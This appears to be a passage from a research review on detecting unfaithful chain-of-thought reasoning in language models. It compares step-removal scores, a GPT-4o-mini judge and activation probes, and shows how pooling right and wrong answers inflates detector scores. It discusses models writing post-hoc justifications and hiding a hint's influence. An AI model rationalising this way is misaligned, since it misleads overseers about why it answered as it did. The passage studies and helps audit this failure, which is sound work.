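The table compares this with detectors that examine the rationale. The judge's figures cover all 1,303 rationales. The other figures cover only the 633 from Llama and Qwen for which the release includes step-removal scores.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
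| Changes in the answer between steps, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Longest link in the premise graph | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| Model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The step-removal score and the premise graph appeared in earlier sections. The second metric measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift as the rationale grows. An entailment model counted the unsupported steps.

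Knowing whether the answer was wrong gave a higher AUROC than any of the metrics. Its lead over the reversed step-removal score could be due to chance, but that score had an advantage because Angdembay and colleagues reversed it only after seeing that it pointed in the wrong direction.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each rationale's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100 without seeing the right answer. It was the only detector that scored higher than the answer key, with 0.782 against 0.703 on the full set. Its ratings therefore reflect more than whether the answer is wrong, although they also predicted wrong answers fairly well (0.684).

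### How pooling flatters a detector

A detector can look useful on a mixed set of answers even if it can't recognise unfaithfulness. Suppose one flags 10% of rationales for right answers and 80% of those for wrong answers, whether or not the rationales are faithful. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Answers | Unfaithful rationales flagged | Faithful rationales flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
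| Right | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0.50 |
| All | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) | 0.65 |

Within each group, the detector performs no better than chance. Pooling the groups raises its AUROC to 0.65 because most of the unfaithful rationales are in the group it flags more often.

This effect could be large in the real data. An AUROC compares every unfaithful rationale with every faithful one. By the release's counts, 49% of these pairs consist of an unfaithful rationale for a wrong answer and a faithful one for a right answer. A detector can rank such a pair correctly just by spotting the wrong answer. The two answers are both right or both wrong in only 42% of pairs.

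Such a detector is still useful for deciding which answers to check, but someone who already knows an answer is wrong learns nothing from it about the rationale. Bentham and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing models, whose faithfulness scores largely followed their accuracy.

### Right and wrong answers separately

On right answers, three of the metrics did moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. The result for one of them, the number of unsupported steps, is less impressive than it looks because longer rationales contain more unsupported steps. The total number of steps did about as well, and when Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, the result was close to guessing.

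No metric did detectably better than chance on wrong answers. A small effect is still possible, since the margin of error for the reversed step-removal score extends to about 0.60. A text classifier trained on the labels also failed.

The judge did better than chance on wrong answers, but its AUROC fell from 0.830 to 0.679. Within any one of the four models, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, so part of the 0.679 comes from differences between models. The size of the drop depended heavily on the subject.

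| Subject | Judge, right answers | Judge, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Logic | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.714 | 0.636 |

In algebra, the judge did almost as well on wrong answers as on right ones, perhaps because an algebraic error is usually visible in the written reasoning. The judge can check whether the wrong answer follows from that error. With a factual question, it may need knowledge of the subject to tell a mistaken belief from an invented reason.

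A faithful rationale for a right answer is usually sound, so a gap or contradiction suggests rationalisation. Honest errors also contain faults, so a fault doesn't distinguish them from rationalised wrong answers. This is probably the general reason for the drop in detection. In the ferry example, the false arrival time of 10:00 appears in both the honest error and the rationalised one.

### The reversed step-removal score

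The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 in its intended direction, so it ranked rationales in the wrong order more often than not. The benchmark's stored scores gave almost the same result (0.348), which rules out a mistake in Angdembay and colleagues' calculation.

| Answer and label | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Right, faithful | 0.230 |
| Wrong, faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 0.397 |
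| Right, unfaithful | 0.405 |

The faithful rationales for right answers had by far the lowest average. This fits the earlier explanation that a model can often recover a right answer after losing a step. It also helps explain why the reversal was strongest among right answers, where the intended AUROC was 0.333. Among wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.470, close to guessing.

A score that works backwards can also mislead researchers who use it to test other detectors. One signal had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the step-removal score but did no better than chance against the human labels. Researchers who checked it only against the step-removal score would have thought it an excellent detector.

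### Probes of two models

The two kinds of error may still be distinguishable, even though the metrics fail on wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues fed Llama and Qwen's finished rationales back to the model that wrote them and trained probes on the activations at the end. They tried every layer and reported the best. To account for picking the best layer, they also shuffled the labels many times and picked the best layer each time. In the table, p is roughly the fraction of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels.

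| Rationales | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.709 (p = 0.01 to 0.03) | 0.616 (p = 0.32) |
| Right answers | 0.759 (p = 0.19) | 0.701 (p = 0.014) |

The probe for wrong answers worked in Llama, where its AUROC was 0.67 when the layer was chosen without using the test data. The probe for right answers worked in Qwen. Llama's 0.759 for right answers is the highest figure in the table, but it isn't reliable because only 26 of those answers had rationales labelled unfaithful.

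In both models, a probe trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa. Unfaithful reasoning might therefore take different forms when the answer is right and when it is wrong, but the samples are too small to establish this.

The probe and the judge seem to detect different things, since their scores were almost uncorrelated on Llama's 144 wrong answers. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.60, and a simple average of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.70. *Catching rationalization in the act* similarly found that probes applied after the reasoning detected hint-induced rationalisation better than a model that read the text.

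Newer detectors also use internal evidence. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced part of the model's computation for each sentence and measured how much its structure differed from that of the written reasoning. Their method outperformed the detectors they compared it with. But on Llama's reasoning about logic puzzles, its F1 was 60.8, lower than the 77.7 the whole-rationale judge scored in the original benchmark, though the test cases may have differed.

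Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tracked how activations changed across layers and through the rationale. With Llama's activations, their detector had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 on the benchmark's four datasets. Llama wrote only some of those rationales, so for the rest its activations show how it processed another model's text. Neither of these two studies reports results separately for right and wrong answers, so part of their scores could come from recognising wrong answers.

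Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on a set containing only wrong answers that the model gave because it had followed a misleading hint. The detector's AUROC was 0.84 with Llama and 0.88 with a small Qwen model. But a rationale in this set counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. Recognising an acknowledgement is probably easier than distinguishing a real reasoning error from a post-hoc justification, so this result doesn't contradict the weak results on FaithCoT-Bench.

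### Rationales written on instruction

Training a good detector takes more than 340 unfaithful examples, and labelling by hand is slow. One shortcut is to have a model write unfaithful rationales deliberately. Angdembay and colleagues gave models maths problems with the correct answers and asked for "a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that led to each answer. For comparison, they collected correct answers that the same models had reached on their own.

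Probes could distinguish these two kinds of rationale in all seven models tested. The researchers then applied them to the human-labelled rationales to see whether the probes had learned anything that also occurs in ordinary outputs.

They did the same with the rationales discussed in the last section, in which the model switched to a right answer after a hint without acknowledging it. The problems were in maths, the hint began "I think the answer is…", and the researchers kept 185 outputs from Llama and 70 from Qwen. The table shows how well probes trained on each kind of rationale worked on Llama's human-labelled outputs, averaged over all layers.

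| Probe trained on | Tested on wrong answers | Tested on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales written on instruction | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Rationales produced under a hint | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the score of 0.616 was significantly better than chance. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain this result, because a probe given only the questions scored 0.413 on the same test. One possible reason for the difference is that a model given a hint still has to answer the question, while a model told to justify a given answer does not.

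The hint-trained probe worked on wrong answers, which is odd because all the hinted answers were right. Perhaps the written reasoning didn't lead the model to its answer in either case, but nobody has identified the shared feature.

The result also depends on the model and the subject. Probes trained on maths hints failed in Qwen, and probes trained on logic hints showed a weak effect in Qwen but none in Llama. Developers who train a detector on constructed examples should therefore test it on human-labelled outputs from the same model. High accuracy on the constructed examples is not enough, since the instructed rationales were easy to detect but training on them did not help the probes detect ordinary ones.

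### How far the labels can be trusted

Almost all of this evidence comes from one benchmark, whose labels have changed. In the original paper, 52% of unfaithful rationales accompanied wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. The earlier labels are no longer public, so nobody can check whether the detectors would show the same pattern on them.

The group of wrong answers is also mixed. The release includes the final answers that a program extracted from the outputs, and the program found no answer for 105 of the 514 rationales in this group. The annotators labelled 80 of those 105 faithful.

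More seriously, the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, so they may have looked harder for faults in those rationales. That would inflate the 69%. Unfaithfulness has no consistent link with wrong answers under Liu and colleagues' measure, which doesn't use human labels.

Angdembay and colleagues reply that the contrast between right and wrong answers remains when they use a separate yes-or-no label from the release. But that label agrees with the main one in 95.7% of cases and comes from the same annotation project, so it would share the annotators' bias. They also point to the hint experiment, which needed no annotators and reproduced the reversed step-removal score. All the answers in that experiment were right, so it can't confirm that detection is harder on wrong ones.

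Mistaken labels could even produce the drop by themselves. If a random share e of the labels is wrong and the two groups are about equal in size, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

A judge whose true AUROC was 0.83 would appear to score 0.68 if about 23% of the labels were wrong. Labels for wrong answers may be less reliable, because the annotators had to guess whether a visible mistake had caused the answer. The judge's AUROC of 0.880 on wrong algebra answers suggests that the algebra labels are fairly consistent, but the logic and factual labels could be much noisier.

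The judge results come from one prompt and one small model, GPT-4o-mini. It dates from 2024, so a current model might do better on wrong answers, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison with one.

### Auditing an answer known to be wrong

By the release's labels, 45% of wrong answers have unfaithful rationales, so an auditor who knows only that an answer is wrong shouldn't assume either kind of error. The step-removal score and the other metrics are not good enough evidence to move the estimate far from 45%.

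A model judge can help decide which cases to examine first. Suppose it flags 60% of unfaithful rationales and 35% of faithful ones, which is plausible for a judge with an AUROC of 0.68. Among 100 wrong answers, it would flag 27 of the 45 unfaithful rationales and about 19 of the 55 faithful ones. A flag would raise the chance that a rationale is unfaithful from 45% to 59%, which is too low to settle a single case. For algebra, the auditor could give the judge's rating more weight.

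If the auditor can run the model again, experiments on the individual case are more informative. In the ferry example, the model answers Calder, and its rationale puts Harrow's arrival at 10:00 instead of 9:50. The auditor can correct that line and have the model continue several times. If it still answers Calder, the answer probably did not depend on the false time.

If the answer changes to Harrow, the false time influenced it, but a cue may have produced the false time. The auditor therefore also needs a prompt audit that includes runs without the passenger's remark. If the slip becomes much rarer in those runs, the rationale probably omits what caused it. If the slip is equally common with every version of the prompt, an honest error is more likely, though not certain.

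An auditor who has only the text can still use the rationale to find where the argument fails. The auditor can then write in an incident report that the arrival time is false, but shouldn't give the false time as the reason the model chose Calder.
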